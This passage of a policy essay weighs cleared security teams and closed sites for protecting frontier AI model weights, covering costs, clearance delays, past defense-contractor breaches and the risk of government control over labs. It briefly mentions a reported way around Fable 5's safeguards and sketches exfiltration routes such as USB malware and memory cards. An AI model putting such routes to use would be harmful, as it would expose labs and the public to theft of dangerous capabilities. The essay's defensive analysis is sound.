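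A closed site would stop nearly all of these workers because they can't come to the site, but so would requiring every new employee to appear in person with a passport before getting a laptop. The site adds more protection against a foreign service that can send a well-prepared person with a convincing history. Private vetting might miss that person, and so might government vetting.

### Copying a model from the outside

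Secure rooms do little to stop distillation, because the copier needs only the model's answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. It said they had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, then trained their own models on Claude's answers. Those figures are Anthropic's own, and outsiders can't easily check how much the rival models gained.

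Distillation gives the copier a model that imitates some of the original's abilities, often at a small fraction of the cost of developing them. It doesn't reproduce the exact model, and the copy can't learn skills that never appear in the original's answers, so a state that wanted the full model would still have a reason to steal the weights.

A lab could prevent this by not selling access to the model. That might work for a while with a model it uses only for its own research, but most labs depend on customers. An ordinary monitoring team can look for many accounts that ask similar questions, share payment details or change targets together when a new model comes out.

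If an intelligence agency told a small cleared team that a particular reseller worked for a Chinese lab, the team could look more closely at the reseller's customers. The advantage might not last long, because the Chinese lab could open new accounts through someone else. The team would still be more useful against this threat than a classified facility.

### What defense contractors have lost

Defense contractors have the longest record of using the arrangements that AI labs might copy. They have cleared staff, accredited rooms and contact with the agencies, but they have still lost important secrets.

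| Loss | Where the material was | Who took it |
|---|---|---|
| F-35 design data, reported in 2009 | Contractors' networks connected to the internet | Hackers, probably Chinese |
| Data on the F-35 and other weapons, 2016 | A small Australian subcontractor's unclassified network | Hackers whom Australia didn't publicly identify |
| Undersea-warfare data, 2018 | A US Navy contractor's unclassified network | Chinese government hackers |
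| NSA documents, 2013 | Classified networks | Edward Snowden, a cleared contractor |
| Secret documents from the NSA and other agencies, discovered in 2016 | Classified systems and offices | Harold Martin, a cleared contractor |

In April 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that intruders had copied several terabytes of data about the design and electronics of the F-35, an American fighter jet built by Lockheed Martin and many suppliers. They didn't reach the most sensitive material, which was on computers with no internet connection. Lockheed disputed the report and said it knew of no breach of classified information. But a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, later pleaded guilty to helping two hackers in China choose which people and files to target at American defense companies.

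In the 2018 case, according to the Washington Post, hackers took 614 gigabytes from a company working for a Navy research center. The files included plans for a new submarine missile, sensor data, and information about submarines' encryption equipment. Each file may have seemed harmless enough to keep on an unclassified network, but officials said the files together could count as classified.

Cleared staff did little to prevent these losses, although it isn't known how many warnings they received. Since the late 2000s, the Pentagon has run a program that shares threat information, some of it classified, with contractors, and for years only companies with facility clearances could join. The warnings may have stopped other attacks, but they can't have been enough to make the contractors' ordinary networks safe.

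The Navy contractor's case is the closest parallel for an AI lab. A lab's weights are not classified, so even a lab with a facility clearance can lawfully keep them on an ordinary commercial network, as the contractor did with its missile plans. A closed site would apply the stricter treatment to the weights. The F-35 report supports that approach, because the intruders failed to get the data on isolated computers.

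Isolated networks have been breached elsewhere. In 2008 a USB drive carried malware onto the US military's classified networks, and Deputy Defense Secretary William Lynn later blamed a foreign intelligence agency. A closed site therefore has to control drives and people as strictly as network connections.

The isolation didn't stop Snowden because he worked inside it. He was employed by the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton at an NSA site in Hawaii, with a Top Secret clearance and the broad access of a systems administrator. He copied documents, carried them out and gave many of them to journalists to expose surveillance. The House Intelligence Committee said he removed about 1.5 million documents. He has denied working for a foreign state, but a spy in his job could have used the same access.

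A small team's clearances wouldn't have helped it identify him as a risk, since he held one too. The stricter rules for the closed site in the SL5 draft address his case more directly. After the leak, the NSA began requiring two systems administrators to work together on sensitive tasks, and the draft likewise requires people to work in pairs around the weights. Two colleagues could still conspire, or one could deceive the other. The draft's cap on outgoing data would slow a transfer over the network, but a terabyte now fits on a memory card smaller than a fingernail. The site would therefore also have to block the machines' ports and search people as they leave.

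Martin's case shows the risk of relying on background checks. He took secret documents home for about twenty years while working for several contractors. He kept his clearance throughout, though his employers and the agencies had many chances to catch him. The FBI arrested him three years after Snowden's leak. Prosecutors didn't show that he passed anything to a foreign power.

These cases show how defenses can fail, but not how often they do, or whether contractors without cleared staff would have done worse. Agencies seldom announce that they stopped a theft, because doing so could reveal how they learned of it, and companies have little reason to describe an attack that nearly worked. Losses from classified networks may also stay secret for longer than losses from unclassified ones.

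### Salt Typhoon

Large American telecom companies already had something like the small cleared team. AT&T and Verizon employ cleared staff to do classified work for the government. Salt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers, breached both companies in an operation that became public in 2024. By the end of that year, the White House had counted nine telecom companies among the victims.

The hackers collected records of who had called whom and intercepted some calls and texts, including those of people involved in that year's presidential campaigns. They also got into systems that phone companies use for court-ordered wiretaps, so China may have learned whom the US government was watching.

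The hackers didn't need especially advanced tools to get in. In August 2025, the NSA, the FBI and agencies from a dozen other countries said the group had had considerable success using publicly known flaws in routers and similar equipment, and that they had not seen it use any secret ones. A White House official had earlier described one victim where a single administrator's account controlled more than 100,000 routers. Companies can install available fixes and limit what one account can do without a classified briefing.

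The cleared employees may have had little to do with those routers if the companies hired them for government contracts, so the case doesn't prove that a cleared security team would be useless. It does show that a company can have many cleared staff and still be badly exposed. The government brought telecom executives to the White House in November 2024 to share intelligence about the hackers. That was too late to prevent the breach, although the intelligence may have helped the companies remove the hackers.

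The phone network also can't be isolated, because its purpose is to connect people. But a lab could train a model on an isolated network and then copy it to the computers that serve customers, though those computers would still be connected to the internet and need good ordinary security.

### From a warning to a repair

Even a timely warning is useful only if somebody can act on it. This is difficult for a small cleared team because the people who receive the classified information usually don't run the servers.

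The cleared employee reads the report in a SCIF and has to leave her notes there. She can't repeat it to the uncleared engineers who must fix the problem, or even give them a hint, since a precise enough hint would disclose the secret. She can ask the agency for a version with the source and method removed. Intelligence agencies often prepare one in advance and call it a tearline, because officers used to tear it off the bottom of the page and hand it over.

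Suppose a source inside a foreign intelligence service tells the NSA that the service has tampered with cooling controllers that one supplier sold to Marram, the invented lab with three cleared security engineers. If Marram suddenly replaced only those controllers, the service might realize that it had an informant.

Marram has 2,000 devices on and around its training network, including servers, cameras, door readers and 100 of the suspect controllers. Its technicians can examine about 100 devices a week closely enough to find the tampering. If they didn't know which devices to suspect, they would need about 20 weeks to check them all. With the complete report, they could check just the controllers in about a week.

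The NSA instead approves one sentence for uncleared staff: "Inspect all remotely managed building equipment for altered software." That covers 300 devices, so the search takes three weeks. The technicians don't learn which supplier or country is involved, but they find the tampering 17 weeks sooner than a full search might have. The wider search also makes it less obvious where the warning came from. Once the technicians find altered software on Marram's own equipment, they can usually study it and discuss the repair among themselves, as long as the cleared engineers don't confirm the secret report behind the search.

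The best argument that secret warnings are useful, even when nobody may repeat them, is that a vague warning can still help people decide where to look first. An outside tip ended the intrusion at the Australian subcontractor, for example. Hackers had been in the company's network since about July 2016, and only one person ran its computers. Australian cyber officials learned of the break-in from a partner organization that November and helped the company remove the hackers, who had already taken much of the data.

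The method depends on trust inside the lab. Marram's technicians would have to spend three weeks on a search that nobody could fully explain to them, perhaps with a training deadline approaching. They might do it once, but if the first two warnings led to nothing, the chief executive would have to firmly support a search after the third. He would need a clearance himself to learn the reason for it.

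Warnings about people are much harder to make vague and still useful. If the NSA hears that a foreign service has recruited an unnamed researcher at Marram, a warning to "look more closely at your researchers" barely narrows the search, and managers might start suspecting everyone born in the country they guess is responsible. If the agency knows the name, the cleared engineers could quietly watch that person's access, but they might not be able to tell the personnel department why it should suspend him. Marram could then tighten the rules for his whole group and ask whether the FBI can build a case from evidence it is allowed to use openly.

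## What would they cost in money, time and talent?

Marram, the invented lab, could probably run its small cleared team for about $2 million a year. A closed development site might cost more than eighty times as much, which a leading lab could still afford. Time and staffing are harder problems, because a Top Secret clearance takes about eight months and many of the researchers who build frontier models can't get one at all.

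### What a secure room costs

A large SCIF costs around $500 per square foot to build, and a small or complicated one often costs more than $1,000, according to Plante Moran (2026), an accounting and consulting firm. The trade magazine Area Development gives an average range of $350 to $1,000. Small rooms cost more per square foot because even a small room needs its own design work, alarm system, entry controls and soundproof door. Adamo Security's *The top factors and applications that increase the price* gives the example of a company that shrinks its planned SCIF from 600 to 300 square feet but doesn't halve the price.

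The cost of a facility also depends on its location. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012) starts from the local price of an ordinary office building and adds factors for special construction and security labor, so an estimate for a lab in San Francisco would start from a high price.

Some projects cost far more than a small office. The Federal Emergency Management Agency expected to pay $6 million to $8 million for a SCIF and cooling unit at its Mount Weather site in Virginia, and expected the work to take two years, according to SamSearch's *Buildout of SCIF* (2025), a summary of a federal notice.

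Running costs are harder to estimate. The Information Security Oversight Office, part of the National Archives, estimated in the early 2010s that protecting classified information cost industry a little over $1 billion a year. The NISP then had roughly 13,000 cleared facilities, so the average was around $90,000 per facility. That average covers both aircraft factories and tiny consultancies that store no classified information, and it is too old to use as a budget.

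The government pays for contractors' background investigations, so Marram wouldn't have to pay for its engineers' investigations. It would have to pay for any private vetting.

### A small cleared team

The estimate below covers Marram's three cleared security engineers and a 600-square-foot SCIF. The price per square foot is a little above Plante Moran's figure of $1,000 for small rooms. Everything else, including the salaries with benefits and overheads, is an assumption.

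| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SCIF | 600 sq ft × $1,200 | $720,000 |
| Classified computers and secure lines | Lump sum | $500,000 |
| Legal work on the facility clearance and foreign investors | Lump sum | $300,000 |
| **Total to set up** | | **$1.52 million** |
| Facility security officer and insider-threat official | 2 × $250,000 | $500,000 |
| Half of the three engineers' time | 3 × ½ × $600,000 | $900,000 |
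| Outside director | Lump sum | $150,000 |
| Alarms, response guards and maintenance | Lump sum | $200,000 |
| **Total per year** | | **$1.75 million** |

Marram would spend about $10.3 million over five years ($1.52 million plus $1.75 million a year). About $7 million of that is pay for the engineers and the two security officials. Using a room in a government building instead of its own would save about $2.2 million. If its own room cost $7 million, the middle of the Mount Weather range, the total would rise to nearly $17 million.

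### A closed development site

For the larger design, we assume that 500 people work inside and that each needs 200 square feet. The construction prices come from the published ranges, though nobody has built a site like this for a frontier lab. The other figures are assumptions.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Secure offices | 100,000 sq ft × $500 | $50 million |
| Secure machine halls | 200,000 sq ft × $1,000 | $200 million |
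| Shielding for racks | 1,000 × $100,000 | $100 million |
| Private vetting | 500 × $10,000 | $5 million |
| **Total to set up** | | **$355 million** |
| Guards | 20 posts × 5 people per post × $120,000 | $12 million |
| Custodians and other security staff | 100 × $400,000 | $40 million |
| Lost research time | 500 × $1 million in pay × 10% | $50 million |
| **Total per year** | | **$102 million** |

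The five-year cost is $355 million + (5 × $102 million), or $865 million. That excludes land, power and AI chips, assuming the lab would need those anyway. If the lab couldn't move its existing chips and had to buy a second set, the cost could grow to many billions. IFP's estimate of tens of billions for full-scale centers presumably includes the computers.

Lost research time is the most uncertain entry. If the site slowed its researchers by 30 percent instead of 10, the total would reach nearly $1.4 billion, and that counts the lost time only as their pay. A lab that fell months behind a competitor could lose much more in sales.

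Still, a leading lab could raise this much. Anthropic's latest valuation as of June 2026 was more than $900 billion, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The estimate for the closed site is less than 0.1% of that.

### How long clearance takes

Contractors' employees now wait an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance and 197 days for a Secret one, according to DCSA figures reported by ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers. The Top Secret wait consists of 20 days to start the case, 97 to investigate the applicant and 126 to decide.

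ClearanceJobs (2026) reported lower figures in March, 227 and 156 days, but they covered only the fastest 90 percent of cases. DCSA has since begun to average all cases, so the increase may not mean that it has become slower. Government-wide figures are also a poor guide for a lab because, as ClearanceJobs points out, they include a very large number of military recruits.

DCSA's backlog fell to 98,000 investigations in January 2026, then rose to more than 152,000 by the quarter that ended in June. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) attributes the increase to new requests from the military and other agencies and to automated alerts about current clearance holders. The council, which oversees reform of federal vetting, reports that investigations kept getting faster despite the rise. But GAO, Congress's audit agency, found that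 average times for first Top Secret clearances increased from fiscal year 2022 to 2025.

AI may shorten the wait for a clearance. In *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026), a DCSA official describes using AI to make very small decisions and then bring the results to a human. But the final decision now takes longer than the investigation, so applicants would still wait months if only the background checks became faster.

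Getting a Top Secret clearance with SCI access can take even longer, from six months to over a year, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

Nobody can say how long Marram's facility clearance would take. Jones reports that DCSA declines to give a timeline and that no official average exists. Older DCSA figures in JD Supra show that companies averaged 2.5 rounds for new and upgraded clearances. Two of the five most common reasons for rejection that Jones lists involve the lack of a need for classified access, which is Marram's weakest point.

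Even the smallest project to build a classified room very rarely gets through bidding, approvals, construction and accreditation in less than six months, according to Adamo Security.

If DCSA accepted Marram's sponsor at once, then cleared the managers and after them the engineers, each in the average 243 days, the process would take 486 days, or about 16 months. Marram could plan its SCIF in the meantime. Interim clearances could shorten the process, while problems with the sponsor or investors could lengthen it.

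Labs release models much faster than the government grants Top Secret clearances. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late November 2025. An engineer who applied for a clearance that day and waited 243 days would have received it in late July 2026. By then Anthropic had released at least Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

Clearance is still useful, since the same engineer can help protect every later model. But a lab can't wait until it has trained an alarming model to ask for cleared staff. The SL5 Task Force wants labs to be able to switch on full protection within six months, which is shorter than the average wait for a Top Secret clearance. Marram also can't clear extra engineers early, because of the rule against keeping a cache of cleared staff.

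A lab could hire people who already hold clearances. The Performance Accountability Council reports that approving a cleared person's transfer takes up to two days within the Pentagon. However, an open security alert can delay the move. Someone who has spent ten years protecting a missile contractor may also know little about training clusters.

### Researchers who can't be cleared

In July 2023, roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated, according to a figure from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology cited in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026). *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* (Kraus, 2025) estimates that about 72 percent of elite AI researchers have undergraduate degrees from other countries.

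Only US citizens can get ordinary clearances, but neither figure shows how many researchers that rule excludes, because many people born abroad have become citizens and some Americans studied abroad. If 70 of a lab's 100 leading researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated, and half of those 70 held US citizenship, 35 would be ineligible. Labs don't publish the true share, so it may be higher or lower.

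Immigrant researchers usually wait years for citizenship. Most immigrants must first get a green card (permanent residence) and then live in the United States for five years. Kraus notes that annual limits on green cards by country can add years to the wait for people from India and China, who make up about a third of elite AI researchers.

Labs are still hiring from abroad. Business Today (2026) counted certified applications for H-1B visas, which let foreign professionals work in the United States temporarily. Anthropic's rose from 10 in the second quarter of 2025 to 59 a year later, and OpenAI's rose from 20 to 63. An application doesn't always mean a new employee, but the people covered can't get a clearance and probably won't become citizens for years.

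Some American researchers will also stay out. The Institute for Law & AI warns that the government's standards on past drug use may disqualify or discourage applicants, especially from Silicon Valley.

The government has made exceptions for scientists it badly needed. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when his team started the first nuclear reactor for the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb program, in December 1942. A scientist in Fermi's position today couldn't attend Marram's briefings, even under the current exception for noncitizens.

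The citizenship rule matters much less for a small cleared team, since even a very international lab can find three suitable Americans. It would matter a great deal for a closed site that admitted only people with government clearances. The SL5 draft avoids the problem by using private vetting, which doesn't require citizenship.

### Eighteen days without foreign staff

At 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter that abruptly barred it from giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models without a license. According to Business Standard, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and gave no reason for the order.

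The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Under American export law, letting a foreign person in California see controlled technology counts as exporting it to that person's country, which lawyers call a deemed export. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

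Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it shut both models off for every customer. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it believed the government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said the method had revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find.

Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* reported that many of Anthropic's employees were foreign nationals. It argued that applying the limits to every lab would make developing frontier models unprofitable and perhaps illegal, because so many foreigners work on them.

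The company's technical staff met Commerce officials the following Monday. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that the government allowed a limited return of Mythos 5 late in the month. On June 30 Lutnick lifted the license requirement for both models, including for deemed exports. The episode lasted 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

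This is strong evidence that a lab can't exclude foreigners overnight, but weaker evidence about a planned closed site, where the lab would have months to decide who works inside and reassign everyone else. Anthropic's staff also kept access to its other models, and the company hasn't published an estimate of how much research it lost.

A site for cleared staff would be harsher than the June order on people with green cards, because they can't get an ordinary clearance. They could have kept working under the order, since they aren't foreign persons under the ordinary export rules.

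The threat remains for other labs and future models. Just Security cites a report that administration officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees of American labs from frontier models, but dropped the idea from the June executive order after companies objected.

Researchers who lose access may also leave. China recruits foreign-trained scientists through government programs, and a researcher who left would take years of knowledge of American training methods. Excluding them could then help China more than the spying it was meant to prevent. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) reports that analysts such as Matt Sheehan think the benefits of hiring Chinese researchers far outweigh the risk of espionage. Nobody has measured the benefits or the risk well, partly because undetected spying goes unrecorded.

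### How secrecy slows research

Even people allowed inside a closed site would work more slowly. AI researchers reuse each other's code and compare failed experiments. If Marram divided its work into compartments, two groups could spend weeks on the same mistake because neither was allowed to describe it to the other. Managers with access to both compartments could warn them, but the warnings would then depend on a few busy people.

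The ban on phones and laptops adds smaller delays. An engineer can't check a failing training run from home, and a researcher who wants help from an outside colleague has to leave the room and describe the problem from memory.

An isolated network slows the work further, because staff have to inspect every new software library before bringing it in. Getting results out of the inner enclosure could also be slow. At the SL5 draft's illustrative cap of one megabit per second, a 10-gigabyte file of experimental results would take about 22 hours to transfer. The lab could reduce these delays by running its analysis tools and its own AI coding assistant inside the site.

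The Manhattan Project is the best-known precedent. Leslie Groves, the general in charge, wanted people to know only what they needed for their jobs. At Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, Robert Oppenheimer persuaded him to allow much freer discussion inside the fence, including a regular colloquium.

Richard Feynman led a computing group at Los Alamos, where young soldiers ran calculations on punch-card machines. He later recalled that they finished three problems in nine months without knowing what the calculations were for. Oppenheimer then got permission to tell them about the bomb. They began improving the method and working at night, and finished nine problems in the next three months, nine times the earlier rate.

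Feynman told this story about thirty years afterward, and there was no comparison group. A ninefold effect is unlikely at an AI lab, because the researchers there already know what they are building. But the story shows that people who understand a project can improve it in ways their managers didn't plan.

Los Alamos also suggests that people at a closed site can work quickly if they talk freely with each other. The scientists had a working bomb a little over two years after the laboratory opened. The same openness helped Klaus Fuchs, a physicist there, pass the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. Compartments might have limited what he learned, but they would also have slowed the work.

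Supporters of tighter security reply that only a few roles need the strictest security. One proposal in Just Security would reserve the most rigorous checks for people who can move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards. If 50 people worked inside Marram's site instead of 500, a 10 percent slowdown would cost $5 million a year in research time instead of $50 million. Marram would save much less if it also wanted to protect its training methods, because many more of its researchers need to know them.

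### Who pays, and why labs spend too little

The SL5 draft leaves nearly all of these costs to the lab, while Harris and Harris, IFP, Gekker and colleagues, and Hersman would have the government pay some or most of them. A cleared contractor can usually recover part of its security costs through the prices it charges the government, but a lab without government contracts can't.

Marram has good reason to pay for the small team itself. Suppose the theft of its best model would cost the company $2 billion in lost profit. At about $2 million a year, the team would pay for itself if it cut the annual chance of theft by a tenth of a percentage point. Finding a sponsor and waiting for clearances would be bigger obstacles than the price.

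The closed site is different because most of the benefit would go to other people. Suppose the same theft would cost the rest of society $20 billion, perhaps by strengthening a hostile military, and that the site would reduce the chance of theft from 10 percent a year to 4 percent. These figures are invented, but they show the problem:

- Marram would avoid an expected loss of 6% × $2 billion = $120 million a year.
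- Everyone else would avoid an expected loss of 6% × $20 billion = $1.2 billion a year.
- The site would cost $865 million ÷ 5 = $173 million a year.

Marram would lose $53 million a year by building the site, but society as a whole would gain more than $1.1 billion. Gekker and colleagues therefore call for public investment in measures that "individual companies cannot justify commercially".

In this example, a subsidy slightly above $53 million a year would be enough to get Marram to build the site, so the government wouldn't have to pay for all of it. The government could instead require every American lab to build one, so that no lab fell behind a domestic competitor by spending more on security. The rule wouldn't apply to foreign competitors, and if the sites slowed research much, those competitors would gain time on every American lab.

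## Could they lead to government control of the labs?

The main political objection to cleared labs is that they could end in de facto nationalization, in which a company stays privately owned but the government makes its most important decisions. A handful of cleared security engineers would give officials little of that power, but a closed site whose whole staff needed government clearances would give them a great deal. When the government clashed with Anthropic in 2026, however, it used purchasing rules and export controls, which can hurt a lab that has no cleared staff.

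### From help to control

The fear is of a gradual slide:

1. A lab comes to depend on clearances because its staff need them to do their jobs.
2. The government can withdraw the clearances, and courts seldom stop it.
3. The lab therefore picks managers and directors whom the government will accept.
4. More of the lab's work becomes secret, so outsiders can't see how officials use their influence.
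5. The government ends up deciding who works at the lab and which models it releases.

Each step makes the next one easier, but a lab could stop after the first. The likelihood of government control depends largely on how many jobs require a clearance. The designs compare as follows for Marram, the invented lab.

| Design | Who needs a government clearance | What stops if the government withdraws them all |
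|---|---|---|
| Small cleared team | Three engineers and a few managers | Secret briefings |
| Closed site with private vetting | Only staff who attend secret briefings | Secret briefings |
| Closed site with government clearances | All 500 people inside | Most frontier research and training |

If Marram's small cleared team lost its clearances, the lab could continue training its next model without interruption. But if all 500 people at a closed site needed clearances, officials could halt the same training run by withdrawing them, without any law that mentions AI. Private vetting avoids this because the lab decides who passes.

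Labs would also depend on the government if they used government-owned data centers. Under IFP's plan, the government would own the most secure ones, so it could deny a lab access even if all the lab's staff had valid clearances.

### Can a court restore a clearance?

The leading case is *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1988. Thomas Egan was a laborer at a Navy base in Washington State that serviced nuclear submarines. The Navy refused him a clearance because he had a criminal record, part of which he hadn't disclosed, and a past drinking problem. It then dismissed him, since every job at the base counted as sensitive.

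Egan appealed to an independent board that reviews federal dismissals. The Court ruled 5–3 that the board could check whether the Navy had followed its own procedures, but not whether Egan was a risk. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that nobody has a right to a clearance and that officials in doubt should refuse one. Lower courts have since applied the same reasoning to employees of private contractors.

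Some claims can still succeed. Four months after *Egan*, the Court allowed a dismissed CIA technician to argue that the agency had violated his constitutional rights. In 2025 a trial judge struck down an order by President Trump that, among other things, suspended clearances at the law firm Perkins Coie. She found that he was retaliating against the firm for its clients and views. Another judge blocked the government from revoking the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers.

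Higher courts can overturn such rulings, and a lab might hesitate to sue the agencies whose warnings it wants. A lab would probably have a reasonable chance of winning if officials had openly punished it for its opinions, but it would have very little chance if they said only that they no longer trusted one of its engineers.

### Managers whom the government can reject

A cleared company's senior manager must hold a clearance, so officials effectively have a veto over who can do that job. William Greene was vice president and general manager of a company that made flight simulators for the Navy. In 1953 the Navy withdrew his clearance over alleged Communist associations, and he lost his job. The Supreme Court ruled for him in 1959 because neither the president nor Congress had authorized a process that kept him from confronting his accusers. President Eisenhower responded by creating a hearing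 procedure that contractors' employees can still use.

Greene waited six years for that ruling. A chief executive who lost a clearance today would have better procedural rights, but her company would still need someone else to run its classified work in the meantime.

The veto could also affect a lab even if nobody uses it. If Marram's board has two candidates for chief executive, and one has publicly attacked the administration, the directors may choose the other to avoid trouble, and nobody outside the boardroom would know. Marram could reduce the risk by putting its classified work in a subsidiary with its own cleared manager, although that would make it harder to use secret warnings in the rest of the company.

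Officials have also used clearances against experts whose advice they disliked. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked Robert Oppenheimer's clearance after he opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. The Department of Energy voided the decision in 2022, 55 years after his death. A lab's safety researchers could face similar pressure if they needed clearances and objected to a government project.

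### Suspended clearances at SentinelOne

Chris Krebs ran CISA, the civilian cyber defense agency, until Trump fired him in November 2020 for contradicting Trump's claims about election fraud. By 2025 Krebs was an executive at the cybersecurity company SentinelOne. On April 9, 2025, Trump revoked his clearance, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Addresses Risks from Chris Krebs and Government Censorship* (2025). Trump also suspended the clearances of people at organizations associated with Krebs, including SentinelOne, while officials reviewed whether those clearances were in the national interest.

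The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Addresses Risks Associated with Miles Taylor* (2025) shows that on the same day Trump suspended clearances at the University of Pennsylvania because of its association with Taylor, a former official who had criticized him. In both cases, people could lose access because of a colleague, regardless of their own record.

SentinelOne said fewer than ten of its employees held clearances and it didn't expect a material effect on its business, according to CRN's *Trump Revokes Security Clearance For Former CISA Director Chris Krebs*. But Krebs resigned within about a week, saying he needed to fight the case from outside the company. Computing's *Trump orders probe and revokes clearance of ex-CISA director Chris Krebs* described the rest of the industry as "cowed into silence".

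The company relied little on clearances, which protected its business. The same would be true of Marram with a small cleared team. But this didn't protect the company's executive from pressure or encourage other companies to speak up. A lab would also stop receiving classified warnings during such a quarrel, even though a foreign intelligence service might be just as interested in its models as before.

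### What the government can classify

Classification would make government control much harder to see. Executive Order 13526, the main set of classification rules, allows officials to classify only information that is "owned by, produced by or for, or is under the control of" the US government. Disclosure must also be likely to damage national security, and the information must fall within a listed category, such as intelligence sources or military plans.

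This rule does not cover Marram's privately developed weights, but it could cover work the company does for the government. If Marram developed a new method of protecting weights in a joint project with the NSA, officials could argue that the method was produced partly for the government. Marram should therefore settle who owns the results before any such work begins.

Storing weights in a government-owned data center might also cause a dispute over whether the government controls them. The order defines control as the authority of the agency that originated the information to regulate access to it. Under that definition, owning the building shouldn't be enough, but a contract that lets an agency decide who may use the weights would strengthen the government's case.

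The protection is limited because a president can rewrite an executive order without Congress. A broader order would still face constitutional challenges if officials used it to stop a company from discussing its own discoveries or to take its property without compensation.

Congress has already gone further for nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about designing nuclear weapons or producing their fuel counts as Restricted Data from the moment it exists, even if a private person works it out alone. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb that its writer had compiled largely from public sources. The government dropped the case after others published similar material.

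An AI model could do what that writer did, but faster. If Marram's model worked out an unpublished weapon design, the design could be Restricted Data even if nobody at Marram had seen a secret document. It is unclear whether the model's weights would count too, and courts have never settled how far the government can apply the act to private ideas. The act covers only nuclear information, so it gives officials no general power over frontier models. A similar law for AI would be a far bigger step toward government control than clearing a security team.

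Patents are another exception. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office can order an inventor to keep an invention secret if a defense agency finds that publishing it would harm national security. Around 6,000 such orders are in force, some on inventions made without government money. An order lasts up to a year but can be renewed, and the inventor can claim compensation. A lab can mostly avoid these orders by keeping its training methods as trade secrets instead of applying for patents.

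### What the public would stop hearing

Even if the weights stay unclassified, the lab may learn important facts it can't repeat. Suppose the NSA tells Marram's cleared engineers that Marram's new model can break into a certain kind of control system. Marram could delay the model, but it might be unable to tell customers why or let outside researchers check whether the NSA was right.

The government already keeps much of its work on frontier models secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that security reviews before release are reasonable, but objects to the White House's plan to keep the review framework secret. She also cites reports that the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. Outsiders who see neither the test nor the result will find it hard to tell a careful security decision from a political favor.

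RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* makes a related criticism of the American testing order of June 2026. The order's threshold is classified, so nobody outside the process can check whether officials apply it equally to every company. The European Union can also demand access to models, but it does so under a published law.

Whistleblowers would face more serious risks. An employee who gives classified information to a journalist can go to prison, even if the information reveals bad management. The former OpenAI researcher who told Harris and Harris about two unfixed security flaws was describing a private company's problems. Telling them could have been a crime if he had learned of the flaws from a classified warning.

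Cleared employees can report wrongdoing to an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees, and federal law protects them from some kinds of retaliation. But these reports rarely become public, so customers or investors might never learn of a danger that a few members of Congress knew about.

People who get access to compartmented intelligence must also agree to submit their writing on related subjects for government review, even after they leave. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's book profits because he had skipped this review, although the government didn't claim in the case that the book contained secrets. OpenAI has said that cleared safety researchers would be involved in its Pentagon work. The review requirement may leave the researchers who know the most about dangerous uses of its models least free to discuss them.

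A small cleared team would leave nearly all of a lab's researchers free of these rules. Labs also already keep many secrets of their own. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to disparage it, with their shares at stake. But a lab can release people from such an agreement whenever it likes, while only the government can declassify information.

### The Pentagon's fight with Anthropic

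Anthropic has faced the most serious test of government leverage so far. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), DCSA gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. In July 2025, Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million.

Anthropic's contract terms prohibited using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to remove all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave it three days to agree. If it didn't, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. That 1950 law lets the government direct private industry for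 national defense.

Anthropic refused, and Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, and issued formal designations a few days later.

The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. But Anthropic expected to lose several billion dollars in 2026 revenue if the full measures stood, because defense contractors and other customers might leave. More than 100 business customers contacted the company about their concerns. Most of the pressure therefore came from the effect on its private business.

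Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts, which disagreed. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She also set aside one of the two designations because the law behind it covers adversaries who might sabotage military systems. The Pentagon had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect.

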